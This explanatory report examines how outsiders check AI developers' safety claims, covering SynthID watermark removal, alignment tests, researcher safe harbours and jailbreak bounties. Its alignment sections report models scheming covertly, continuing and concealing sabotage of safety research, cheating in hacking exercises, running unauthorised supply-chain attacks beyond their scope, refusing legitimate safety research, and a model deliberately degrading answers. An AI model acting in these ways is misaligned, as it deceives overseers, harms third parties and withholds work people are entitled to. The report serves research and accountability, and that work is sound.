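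Google spokesperson Myriam Khan denied this, saying, "It is incorrect to say this tool can systematically remove SynthID watermarks." Weatherbed, who had not tried the tool, concluded that an unskilled person could not simply download it and remove or add Google's watermark.

The two sides disagreed less than the headlines suggested. Aloshdenny admitted that he had not deleted the watermark and could at best make the detector fail to find it. That is enough to hide an image's origin, and it counts as removal under the definition most researchers use. Khan denied that the tool worked "systematically", which leaves open whether it works on one image in ten or nine in ten. Weatherbed's report gives no success rate from either side.

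Aloshdenny's account also conflicts with part of Google's description of SynthID. He claimed to have found a pattern that many images share, but Gowal and colleagues say they trained the encoder to fit each mark to its image, so that a mark taken from one image should not work on another. Both could be partly right if the marks vary but share some features. There is some evidence of this for other systems. *Watermarks Attack Watermarks* (2026) reports that a small classifier can tell, without access to the detector or its keys, which of several watermarking methods marked an image.

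### Why outsiders cannot settle such disputes

Outsiders need Google's detector to check a claim about SynthID, and Google controls access to it, though it has gradually widened that access. *SynthID Detector* (Kohli, 2025) announced a verification portal in May 2025, and people can now check files in Gemini, Search and Chrome, according to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*. By May 2026, people had used the check in the Gemini app 50 million times, according to PPC Land.

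However, a chatbot's answers are an unreliable way to test whether an attack worked. In July 2026, the fact-checking site Lead Stories (2026) found that when a user uploaded a second file in a conversation, Gemini appeared to repeat its result for the first. A tester who uploaded a watermarked image and then an attacked copy would have concluded that the attack had failed, even if it had worked. Google told Lead Stories on 16 July that it had resolved the problem.

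Even a correct answer leaves out the detector's false-alarm rate and version. Gowal and colleagues explain that Google can update a detector at any time, although the mark in an image already online stays the same. If the method that Aloshdenny said worked in April fails a month later, outsiders cannot tell whether he was wrong or Google had repaired the weakness. A repair would be good for the public but leave his original claim unresolved.

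As with text, Google has a reason to restrict access to its detector, since attackers could use the detector's answers to guide a search. Google can limit the number of queries, but that would also limit honest testers. UnMarker does not need the detector's answers, so restricting access does not protect against it and only makes UnMarker's results harder to check.

An independent laboratory could avoid this problem by mixing marked, attacked and unmarked images, sending them to Google without saying which was which, and publishing the results with the detector's threshold. Both sides would have to accept those results, and Google could keep the detector's workings secret.

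### Forged image marks and audio

There is less evidence on spoofing than on removal. Aloshdenny said he could insert SynthID's mark into other pictures, but Weatherbed did not test that claim either. Gowal and colleagues discuss several defences, including one that accepts a mark only if the picture also resembles one in a database of generated images. They do not report how often a forger would succeed against these defences.

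A mark can also mislead when nobody has forged it. OpenAI says its checker looks for signs that its tools "processed" a file. If someone edits a genuine photograph with one of those tools, the result may carry the same mark as an image generated from scratch. A politician embarrassed by a real photograph could then cite the mark on an edited copy as evidence that the event never happened.

Companies have expanded audio watermarking faster than they have published evidence about it. Google had marked the equivalent of 60,000 years of audio by May 2026, according to PPC Land, and OpenAI began adding SynthID to supported audio on 31 July. Gowal and colleagues say their conclusions about deployment and threats also apply to audio, but their experiments cover only images. The 99.98% result therefore does not show how well the mark in a voice recording survives a phone call, a change of speed or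 a deliberate attack. Outsiders need to test audio separately, measuring both how well the mark survives and the quality of the sound.

Since July, OpenAI has let developers check images and audio for watermarks through its programming interface instead of uploading files one at a time. Researchers could use this to measure how often attacks remove the watermark across thousands of files, though attackers could use it too. Results for OpenAI's files might not apply to Google's, because the two companies could use different versions of SynthID or different detection thresholds.

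### Whether watermarks still help against careless users

OpenAI adopted SynthID for images in May 2026 and makes modest claims for it. The Verge quotes the company as saying, "No detection method is foolproof." If its checker finds no watermark or metadata, OpenAI draws no firm conclusion about where the image came from.

The best argument for image watermarks is that most people who spread fakes never try to remove the watermarks. In the summer of 2026, a hoax image of the US senator Mitch McConnell circulated while he was out of public view after going to hospital. The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* reports that SynthID identified the image even after people had screenshotted it and shared it on several platforms. Metadata would probably not have survived this. Aloshdenny similarly praised SynthID for making misuse hard enough that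 most people would not bother.

Kassis objects that companies and governments have come to rely on watermarks as their main defence against fakes. Detecting one hoax image shows that a watermark can work, but not how many other fakes escaped detection. Removing watermarks may also quickly become easier once somebody publishes a tool, just as people already publish retrained models.

Both arguments are sound, because one concerns the pictures the detector flags and the other concerns those it doesn't. Suppose 1,000 pictures go viral and 100 of them carry SynthID marks. At Google's published rates, the detector would flag all 100 and about one of the other 900, so about 99% of the flagged pictures would carry the mark. If the makers of 20 marked pictures removed the marks first, the detector would correctly flag the remaining 80 and still wrongly flag about one. A flag would be almost as reliable,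 but the unflagged pictures would include 20 more fakes, along with any from generators that add no mark.

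## Outside checks of alignment results

Claims about alignment are harder to check than claims about watermarks, which testers can check by attacking a watermark and then running the detector to see whether the attack worked. A model is well aligned if it reliably pursues the goals its developer intended and stays within the limits its developer set. A claim that training has improved a model's alignment therefore covers everything the model might do for its users, and testers see only a tiny part of that.

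UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment*, published in November 2025, describes testing a model's alignment as a much harder scientific problem than testing its ability. Testers can find out whether a model can write a computer virus by asking it for one, but to find out whether it would secretly sabotage its user's work, they have to give it an opportunity, and they may not guess which opportunities matter.

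Suppose the library from the earlier sections lets its chatbot order new books and claims that the chatbot never secretly favours one publisher. People who test a filter can aim every attempt at the failure they are looking for, but nobody knows what would trigger this favouritism. The chatbot might favour the publisher only for children's books, or only when no librarian checks the orders. If it did so in one order in 2,000, an inspector who examined 300 random orders would have an 86% chance of finding nothing wrong.

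The chatbot might also recognize that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result. A chatbot that orders fairly only during tests would pass every one. Evaluation awareness matters less in a jailbreak test, because a dangerous answer is just as dangerous if the model suspected a test.

### Training against covert actions

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported an attempt to remove such behaviour through training. They looked for covert actions, such as withholding or distorting information. According to eWeek's *AI Might ‘Scheme’ Less Thanks to This OpenAI Research*, they found cases in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

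OpenAI and Apollo researchers then retrained o3 and o4-mini using deliberative alignment, a method that teaches a model to reason about written safety principles before it acts. They wanted the models to follow the principles and not merely avoid getting caught. Digital Watch's *Researchers for OpenAI and Apollo find scheming behaviour in frontier AI models* reports that, in test environments unlike those used in training, the rate of covert actions fell about thirtyfold, from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini, though a few serious failures remained. Because the environments were new, it is unlikely that the models had simply learned the right answers to particular scenarios.

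The models also became more likely to recognise tests, which makes the drop in covert action harder to interpret. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reports that the models often mentioned a possible test in their reasoning, and that the researchers established a causal link between this awareness and lower rates of covert action.

Suppose o3 takes no covert actions when it recognises a test, and that it recognised no tests before training and a share *a* of them afterwards. If training changed nothing else, the rate of covert actions would fall from 13% to 13% × (1 − *a*). For the rate to reach 0.4%, *a* would have to be about 97%. A smaller share would mean that training also improved how o3 behaves when it does not recognise a test.

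However, the calculation also assumes that o3 is equally likely to recognise any test. Scenarios that tempt a model to deceive may be the most obviously artificial. If o3 learned to recognise exactly those in which it would have misbehaved, recognising 13% of the tests would produce the whole drop. OpenAI and Apollo acknowledged that training might remove the behaviour or teach the model to hide it better, and that "both outcomes look the same from the outside".

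Apollo was OpenAI's partner in this work, not an outside critic. This let the researchers read the models' reasoning. An outsider who saw only the models' actions could have confirmed the drop but would have found it much harder to discover that awareness contributed to it. The partners also deserve credit for publishing a result that weakens their own headline figure. But they developed the training and measured its success together, so a separate team would need to repeat the experiment with its own scenarios to confirm the thirtyfold drop independently.

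### Two competitors test each other

In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal alignment tests on the other's public models, and both published their findings on 27 August. OpenAI (2025) called the exercise the first of its kind. Developers normally choose the tests for their own models, but in this exercise a rival chose them.

eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI* lists the models. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, explain that Anthropic looked at flattery of the user, whistleblowing, self-preservation and help with misuse, as well as the ability to undermine safety tests. They used simulated situations and switched off some of the safeguards outside the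 models.

Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that none of the models appeared seriously misaligned. OpenAI's o3 was the most robust. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini cooperated with misuse more often, for example by giving detailed instructions for making drugs. The good result for o3 is more credible because it came from Anthropic, which had no commercial reason to praise the model.

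OpenAI responded that GPT-5, which it launched after the tests, was substantially better on flattery and factual errors. Google gave a similar answer when the GAO tested an older Gemini. Such answers may be true, but they replace a measurement by a rival or the GAO with the developer's own.

Both companies acknowledged the limits of the exercise. OpenAI said the tests looked for tendencies and were not full assessments of a threat, and Anthropic's team called the science of alignment testing "new and far from mature". As competitors, each could gain by embarrassing the other, but each also knew that the other was about to publish results on its models. Because both companies used simulations, a model that behaved well only in tests could have passed both sets.

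### Would Claude sabotage safety research?

UK AISI, which also attacks developers' jailbreak classifiers, has concentrated its alignment tests on the danger that models will sabotage the research they assist with. AI companies increasingly use their own models as research assistants. A model acting to prevent changes to its successors could weaken the successors' safeguards by writing poor training data or putting a subtle bug in a monitoring program.

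*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes the tests behind the November 2025 announcement. The tests covered Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, and GPT-5. The researchers used Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic in which a second model plays the user and invents the output of any software the tested model tries to run. Sonnet 4.5 was the second model in every test, including the tests of Sonnet 4.5 itself.

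Petri's simulations were often unconvincing, so the researchers built their own version on top of Petri. They recorded how Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, communicates with Anthropic's servers, and used the recordings to simulate a copy of the assistant working inside the company. Each scenario combined a research goal, such as making models less inclined to preserve themselves, with a job, such as writing training examples. In some scenarios the research would change the tested model itself, and in some the model worked without a human user.

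The researchers confirmed no sabotage in any of the four models. A grading model flagged a few cases, but human reviewers judged all the cases they sampled to be false alarms, usually because the tested model had given a reasonable justification for a poor choice. Without confirmed sabotage, the researchers found it hard to tune the grader and could not directly measure how often it would miss real sabotage.

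The researchers did find that Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 frequently refused to help. The models objected to some of the research goals, to taking part in their own training, or to making large changes without human approval. Overall, it made no difference whether the research threatened the tested model itself. Sonnet 4.5 also refused to help format some text for the researchers' paper because it objected to assisting with research on deception. An open refusal is much less dangerous than sabotage because the user knows about it, but a company that relied on these models for safety research would still get less research done.

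In April 2026, UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* reported a second round with 297 scenarios and a new kind of test. In the new test, the researchers had another model begin to sabotage a task, then cut the record off partway and gave it to the tested model as its own history. The tested model could then correct the damage or continue the sabotage. The new test also gave the graders examples of real sabotage, which the first round lacked.

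| Model | Began sabotage unprompted | Continued sabotage already under way | Hid its intention when it continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Never | 7% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Never | 4% | 5–8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Never | 3% | 5–8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Never | 0% | – |

The last column shows how often the model presented its work to the user as harmless in cases where the history included reasoning about sabotage and the model continued it. UK AISI does not know why Mythos Preview did this so much more often than the other models. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 almost never refused to help with safety research, so the refusals of the previous autumn had largely stopped.

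The absence of unprompted sabotage is only weak evidence that these models do not sabotage safety research. If the 297 scenarios were a random sample, finding no failures would put the true rate below about 1%, by the arithmetic used earlier for attacks. But the researchers wrote the scenarios themselves. A company might also give its research assistant a million tasks, and a rate below 1% could still mean thousands of failures. Souly and colleagues point out that a model might wait until it was confident that nobody would notice.

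The continuation results are less direct evidence, since a model may never inherit another's sabotage in practice. UK AISI argues that they are still useful, for example because researchers who use several models could have one take over another's unfinished work. It is not yet clear whether a model that continues sabotage is also more likely to start it.

Good behaviour in these scenarios also did not carry over to a different kind of task. In July 2026, UK AISI published a study of cheating in hacking exercises, where models must find hidden strings of text by an approved route. The Decoder reports that all five models tried to get around the rules. Opus 4.7, which had never continued sabotage, cheated in 9.1% of runs, Mythos Preview in 7.8%, and the three OpenAI models in 11.4% to 14.1%. Cheating in an exercise is less serious than undermining safety research, but a developer who reported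 only the sabotage results would make Opus 4.7 look more dependable than it was.

### GPT-6 Astra and the limits of its task

The sharpest disagreement between a developer and an outside tester is over GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI said in its safety overview that Astra was significantly less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to take destructive or unauthorised actions in realistic browsing and office tests. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes an OpenAI comparison in which Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did.

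UK AISI tested Astra before its release and found the opposite pattern. The model worked on a security exercise in a simulation that also contained software projects outside the task's scope. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply chain attack, in which an attacker slips harmful code into software that other people use, in 29.2% of runs. Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

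After UK AISI rewrote the instructions to make clear that only certain local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target. It often requested permission first, which the two older models never did, and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this reply as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic.

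OpenAI's classifiers, which should block this activity, were off. That was a fair way to test OpenAI's claim, which was about Astra's own behavior and not what the finished product lets through. But the 29.2% measures skill as well as willingness. A less capable model might start just as many attacks and finish fewer, so the gap between Astra and Sol could exaggerate the difference in willingness. However, UK AISI also found that Astra carried out unsanctioned attack activities in general at a higher rate than the older models.

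UK AISI considers the models' awareness of the simulation the main limitation of its results. In the Apollo study, awareness made models behave better. In UK AISI's tests, it could have had the opposite effect, because a model may be more likely to attack targets it has recognized as not real, since doing so would harm no one. The true rate could therefore be higher or lower than 29.2%.

Events outside simulations suggest that the behaviour is not just a product of artificial tests. UK AISI's *Incident Report* says that on 28 July 2026 the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a routine hacking evaluation. The agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". They had open internet access, and the institute had disabled some safety filters. A follow-up listed on UK AISI's *Blog* in October examines why Anthropic's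 Mythos 5 pursued a supply chain attack in that incident. However, agents in such an exercise might mistake real systems for part of the test, so the incident does not prove that they would behave the same way in ordinary work.

The UK tests contradict the broad claim that Astra stays within its authorised limits better than Sol, but they do not show that OpenAI's figures of 48% and 0% were wrong, because those come from a different test. Other outside evidence partly supports OpenAI. Futurum's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that Apollo found a much lower rate of data falsification in Astra than in Sol, but says that outside testing overall "adds texture rather than reassurance".

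OpenAI published the unfavourable findings in Astra's system card but, as Socket notes, left them out of the launch announcement. On 9 September, six days after publication, OpenAI revised the card to explain which alignment tests it had built after training and how one trap for the model related to that training. These details matter because a model may do well in situations similar to its training examples without behaving better elsewhere. OpenAI also warns in the revised card that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings", which accurately describes the gap between OpenAI's 0% and UK AISI's 29.2%.

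### Repeating the finding that models recognise tests

A published alignment result may be wrong, or apply only to the models and scenarios in the original experiment, so other researchers need to repeat it. One example is research on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested. Needham, Edkins and colleagues published *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* in 2025. Souly and colleagues reused the paper's questions on newer Claude models, with records of real work for comparison.

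The researchers showed each model a record of a task and asked whether it came from a test. In a second method, they gave the model two records and asked which was more likely to be the test. The real records came from UK AISI's own use of Claude Code. The researchers ran summaries of the same tasks through their simulation, so some pairs differed in setting but not in type of work.

The models could usually tell the sabotage scenarios apart from real use, but not the ordinary programming tasks in the improved simulation. On those tasks, the best model chose correctly 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and most models did worse than chance. The models' explanations often mentioned the unusually sensitive, high-stakes work in the sabotage scenarios, which suggests that the subject revealed that it was a test more than any flaw in the simulation did.

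Souly and colleagues argue that this kind of suspicion may do limited harm to a test. If a company really gave a model such sensitive work, the model would presumably suspect a test then too, and behave as it had in the simulation. This argument works well for tests of exactly the work a model will do, but less well if the model later meets a dangerous opportunity during a routine job.

The result also depends on how researchers measure awareness. Without prompting, the early Opus 4.5 mentioned a possible test in 12.7% of cases when it answered directly and 17.1% when it reasoned first, compared with 26.5% and 36.3% for Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but the researchers could not read its reasoning. When asked, however, the early Opus 4.5 was at least as good as Sonnet 4.5 at recognising tests. A developer's report that a model rarely mentions being tested therefore does not show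 that the model rarely recognises tests.

The April 2026 tests extended the finding to four more Claude models, all of which reliably distinguished the sabotage scenarios from real use when asked. The tests did not measure how much this recognition changes behaviour, but researchers at OpenAI write that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests, citing work on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's o3.

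### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

In August 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude could do some alignment research itself. The company had Claude search for training methods that would reduce ten kinds of failure in other models, including deception, flattery and compliance with a jailbreak. Anthropic reported that Claude found a fix for all ten without making the models less capable.

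The best-known figure from this work is that automated researchers closed 85% of the "safety gap" for deception, while human researchers closed 20%. The gap is the distance between a model's original score and a perfect one:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (100% − old score)

If a model behaved honestly on 60% of a benchmark's questions, closing 85% of the gap would raise its score to 94%, and closing 20% would raise it to 68%. "Mitigated" therefore means the failure became less common on the benchmark, not that it disappeared. The 85% figure is for deception, one of the ten failures.

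The comparison between Claude and human researchers may be uneven. Anthropic credits Claude's result to repeated testing, and a caption in its technical account describes the human entry as "ideas from experienced researchers". If the people had fewer chances to test and revise their ideas, part of the difference comes from the number of attempts rather than the quality of the ideas. A company may reasonably prefer a system that can run many experiments cheaply, but that doesn't mean the system has better ideas.

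Trying many methods also makes it more likely that one will appear to work by chance. If a benchmark score varies by chance with a standard deviation of two points, and a researcher tries 100 methods that do nothing, the best will appear to improve the score by about five points. Anthropic guarded against this by trying the winning methods on benchmarks it had withheld from Claude, and they still worked. They also worked on models larger than those Claude had used in its search, up to 4.7 times larger according to the announcement, though the caption refers to a model 4.5 times larger. The difference matters little, since success at either size wouldn't establish whether the methods would work on a model 100 times larger.

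Anthropic also checked the methods with Petri, which holds long conversations with a model and tries to draw out bad behaviour. This is a harder test than a fixed list of questions, but Souly and colleagues' experience with an earlier version is a reason for caution. When Sonnet 4.5 compared sabotage scenarios from the two simulations, it judged the original Petri's to be more like a test 74% of the time. If a training method taught a model to recognise benchmarks and Petri conversations, the model could score well on both without becoming more honest with its users.

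An outside replication would have to separate these explanations. A team with the training methods could apply them to a different family of models, write new tests after training, and measure evaluation awareness before and after training. If deception fell by a similar amount and the models became no better at spotting tests, Anthropic's claim would be much stronger. The team would also need to give human researchers as many experiments as Claude had before repeating the comparison of 85% with 20%.

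## Who is allowed to test, and what gets published

Most outside tests depend on the developer's cooperation. For example, a team that wanted to repeat Anthropic's alignment experiments would first have to ask Anthropic for the training methods. Testers have to get access to the model, keep that access while running tests the terms of service forbid, report what they find, agree on a delay, and then publish. The developer can stop or narrow the result at each step.

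### Getting access and keeping it

Anyone with an account can try to bypass a public chatbot's safeguards, but the developer can close the account. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues found that leading companies' terms of service prohibited jailbreaks and let them close accounts without explanation or appeal. They knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist Reid Southen, a co-author of the paper, over tests that revealed a "visual plagiarism problem" in its image generator.

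These cases come from the researchers' own experience and informal conversations with colleagues, so they show that suspensions happen but not how often. They also leave out people who were too worried to start testing.

The risk of account suspension affects which models people test. Longpre and colleagues noticed that much of the research used Meta's Llama 2, partly because researchers can run it on their own computers without an account. This helps explain why many of the tests in earlier sections used small Llama models instead of the products most people use.

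Some tests require more access than an ordinary account provides. For example, outsiders cannot measure how well Google's text watermark survives while Google keeps its detector private. Companies run access programmes for researchers, but they choose who gets in. Some applicants never heard back, and Longpre and colleagues describe a strong impression that knowing OpenAI staff helps.

Researchers also worry about lawsuits. In the United States, a company could try to sue them under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorised access to computers, or under a copyright law against bypassing technical locks. When the New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI argued that the newspaper's tests of its model amounted to hacking.

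### Promises not to sue or ban researchers

Longpre and colleagues ask companies for two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue anyone who tests its models in good faith and follows published rules. Under a technical safe harbour, it would try not to penalise these testers' accounts and would offer an appeal if it did. In return, researchers would protect users' privacy, report weaknesses promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

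An attacker could claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection should depend on what a person did, which a court can examine afterwards. This works well for lawsuits but less well for account bans, because a company has to decide quickly whether to block somebody who appears to be building a weapon. For bans, Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or non-profits vet researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse.

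UK AISI ran its automated attack on Claude and GPT-5 from accounts exempt from bans, which shows that a technical safe harbour is practical. But Anthropic and OpenAI gave that exemption to a government body they already worked with, and a graduate student would have had no such protection.

Other proposals build on the same idea. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) points out that the US Congress encourages companies to protect security research but not AI safety research. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that companies make these promises by contract without waiting for a law, and also promise not to retaliate against people who report weaknesses.

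Developers have adopted only part of this. After seeing a draft of the 2024 paper, OpenAI extended its legal safe harbour to some research on model safety. Its terms on the bounty platform Bugcrowd promise protection for research on "model issues". Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) promises not to sue people who look for flaws in its websites and computer systems, but excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models". Anthropic welcomes reports of jailbreaks by email, but a researcher who sends one may have no promise that covers the testing. Anthropic also keeps sole discretion to decide who acted in good faith, which Longpre and colleagues consider the most important thing to change.

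In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) published a standard safe harbour for AI research that any company can adopt. CyberScoop reports that it builds on a US Justice Department decision four years earlier to stop charging good-faith security researchers. In May 2026, HackerOne's record of Anthropic's old disclosure programme listed a safe harbour for security research, but the field for AI research was empty. This is weak evidence of Anthropic's position because the programme had stopped taking reports.

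### Hidden limits on Claude Fable 5

Even a tester with secure access can get a misleading result if the developer changes the model without telling them. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, its 319-page system card included a paragraph about requests for help with cutting-edge AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Fable 5 would answer such requests with deliberately reduced effectiveness. Anthropic had disclosed the policy, but users could not tell when it affected an answer, whereas the limits on hacking and biology came with a visible notice.

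Researchers protested within hours, including safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. The open-model researcher Nathan Lambert called the policy "anti-science". Anthropic apologised on 10 June and said it would make the limits visible.

Suppose an outsider had tested Fable 5 on AI research tasks, 60% of which the unrestricted model could solve. If the hidden limits applied to four fifths of the tasks and halved the model's success rate on those, its score would have been 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 60% = 36%. The tester would have concluded that Fable 5 was much less capable of speeding up AI development than it was. If a visible notice had marked the affected answers, the tester could have removed them or reported them separately.

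Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, but they could have affected most requests from someone testing this subject. They could also have weakened Fable 5's help with safety research if the software had mistaken that research for AI development. Goldman describes no outside test that the limits spoiled, and Anthropic reversed the policy within about a day. But no outsider could have detected the problem from a single answer, so anyone who tests a hosted model has to trust the developer to disclose such changes.

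### What the bounties pay for

Anthropic and OpenAI both pay for universal jailbreaks, but only from people they have accepted. Anthropic ran a short contest in May 2025, and its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) is open all year. OpenAI (2025) invited applications for a biology and chemistry bounty in July 2025, and followed it with the *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) in September and the *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) in April 2026. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) replaced these contests with a continuing private programme.

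| Bounty | Who may enter | Bar for the top reward | Top reward | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Invited people, including successful applicants | A universal jailbreak for weapons topics on an unreleased system | $25,000 | Not stated in the announcement |
| OpenAI, July and September 2025 | Invited people and vetted applicants | One prompt that gets answers to all ten questions | $25,000 | Covers prompts, answers, findings and messages |
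| Anthropic, March 2026 | Accepted applicants | A new universal jailbreak that reveals detailed information on biological threats | $35,000 | Covers all jailbreaks, even after Anthropic has fixed them |
| OpenAI, April 2026 | Invited people and vetted applicants | One prompt that gets answers to all five questions | $25,000 | Covers prompts, answers, findings and messages |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | Accepted applicants | A universal jailbreak that defeats OpenAI's set biology challenge | $50,000 | Non-disclosure agreement |

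OpenAI's change from ten questions to five could make it much easier for a prompt to get every answer. If a prompt has an 80% chance of getting each answer, independent of the others, its chance of getting them all is 11% with ten questions and 33% with five. But the five questions may be harder than the ten were, and only people bound by the agreement know what they are.

Both companies also use their own judgement in deciding what to pay. Anthropic pays on a sliding scale and decides alone whether an answer is harmful enough to qualify, while OpenAI may pay smaller amounts for partial success. Anthropic gives participants free access to a copy of its latest model with the same classifiers as the public version, which removes much of the cost of testing.

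OpenAI also opened a public safety bounty in March 2026. The bounty excludes jailbreaks but covers prompt injections that work at least half the time. An injection that worked one time in ten would not qualify, although an attacker could try it on more people.

### What it means when nobody wins

A bounty may go unclaimed because the defence is strong or because the people who could have beaten it did not take part. Suppose a universal jailbreak exists and each skilled tester has an independent 20% chance of finding it. If ten of them enter, the chance that they all fail is about 11% (0.8^10). If only two enter, it is 64% (0.8^2). When nobody wins, a reader who initially saw a 50% chance that the jailbreak existed should lower that estimate to about 10% in the first case and 39% in the second.

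Skilled people have good reasons not to enter. An academic who needs to publish gains little from a contest that keeps jailbreaks secret even after they are fixed, and a hobbyist who wants public credit can post a jailbreak on social media instead. Both companies also choose among applicants, and may reject someone who would have succeeded.

Some of the strongest attacks on Anthropic's classifiers have come from outside its bounties, including UK AISI's automated attack and the experts' jailbreaks of the intermediate system, so a count of bounty winners would omit them.

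Confidentiality further weakens the evidence, because a winner needs the developer's permission to announce the result. Outsiders who hear nothing cannot tell whether everyone failed or someone succeeded without announcing it. Developers could make an unclaimed prize more informative by publishing the number of experienced entrants, the hours they spent and the best partial result. Anthropic has published much of this for some of its earlier contests.

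### The case for keeping attacks secret

Testers normally tell the developer about a weakness and wait before publishing it. How long they wait depends on the rules they are under. Longpre and colleagues suggest about 90 days. In its disclosure policy, Anthropic tells people who find flaws in its computer systems to wait for its written notice, but sets no deadline for giving it. It says it supports their right to publish and wants only to coordinate the timing. Testers in its jailbreak bounty may have to wait indefinitely.

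There is a good case for never publishing some details. A company can usually fix an ordinary software flaw, and the published details then do little harm. But UK AISI doubts that a single fix would stop its automated attack, so publishing the full method could help people attack the next classifier too. On Anthropic's draft severity scale, a jailbreak gets the full score for discoverability if it is public and zero if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, so publishing one can raise its severity rating.

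However, in the same post, Anthropic endorses the security profession's long-standing view that responsible public disclosure helps defenders more than attackers. That view is hard to reconcile with a bounty that keeps jailbreaks secret after Anthropic has fixed them. A fixed jailbreak might still work with small changes or on a competitor's model, but that risk should shrink over time.

Testers can keep an attack secret and still publish evidence of how well it works. They can report the model's version, the date, the number of attempts, the grading standard and the success rate, and give the attack to a second team to confirm the results. UK AISI came close to this, but the teams that reproduced its attack worked for the developers. An independent team would give readers more reason to trust results they cannot check themselves.

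### Why published results point in different directions

Davies says it is hard for outsiders to follow the state of jailbreaking. Models look easy to break on social media and hard to break in some company papers, while academic results are difficult to interpret. He attributes this mostly to differences in what each group tests. A company may report strong results on the subjects it guards most closely, while people on social media post offensive replies on subjects it barely guards. Academics often test models they can download, so their results may be of little use for judging a chatbot protected by several classifiers.

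Selective reporting widens these differences. Suppose 100 people each spend an evening trying to break the library chatbot, and five succeed. Those five post their results, and the other 95 don't post because they have nothing interesting to show. Someone who reads only the posts sees five successes and no failures, while the library can truthfully announce that its chatbot withstood 95% of its attackers. Researchers have a similar incentive to report successes, because a new attack that works is easier to publish than one that fails.

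Defences look weaker than they are when failed attacks go unpublished, but developers can make them look stronger by choosing which tests enter a system card and which of those results appear in the launch announcement. If a mediocre defence has a 50% chance of passing each of six independent tests, there is a 98% chance that it passes at least one, and the developer can report only that result. A missing result may mean that the developer withheld it or never ran the test. When VentureBeat found no prompt-injection benchmark for Google's Gemini 3 models, readers could not tell which had happened.

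Developers' policies do little to correct this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Anthropic's policy 90% for sharing results but 50% for replication by outsiders. Anthropic had promised to publish summaries and key materials, but had not promised to have anyone else repeat the tests.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring in independent evaluators and give them access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar promise. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) explains what such evaluators could check that other outsiders cannot. They could test whether a company's monitoring catches misbehaviour by the AI agents its own staff use, and whether those agents can get round limits on their access.

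Testers could also examine versions of a model saved during training. During one stage of training, the share of cases in which OpenAI's o3 mentioned being tested rose from 2% to more than 20%. Some bad behaviour may become common during training and then disappear from view, so a tester who saw only the finished model would miss it. Access to earlier versions would also help show whether training in OpenAI and Apollo's experiment removed o3's covert behaviour or taught the model to hide it.

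Two pilots show the value and limits of access. In March 2026, one person from METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. METR said some would have been very hard to find without technical knowledge of Anthropic's systems. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. They could not question the model involved or examine the infrastructure data directly.

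Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous access for evaluators and a public report at least every three months. If a developer can choose when to invite evaluators, it may invite them when it expects favourable results. Under this proposal, developers could remove sensitive information from a report but not unfavourable findings, and evaluators would state whether the removals affect their conclusions.

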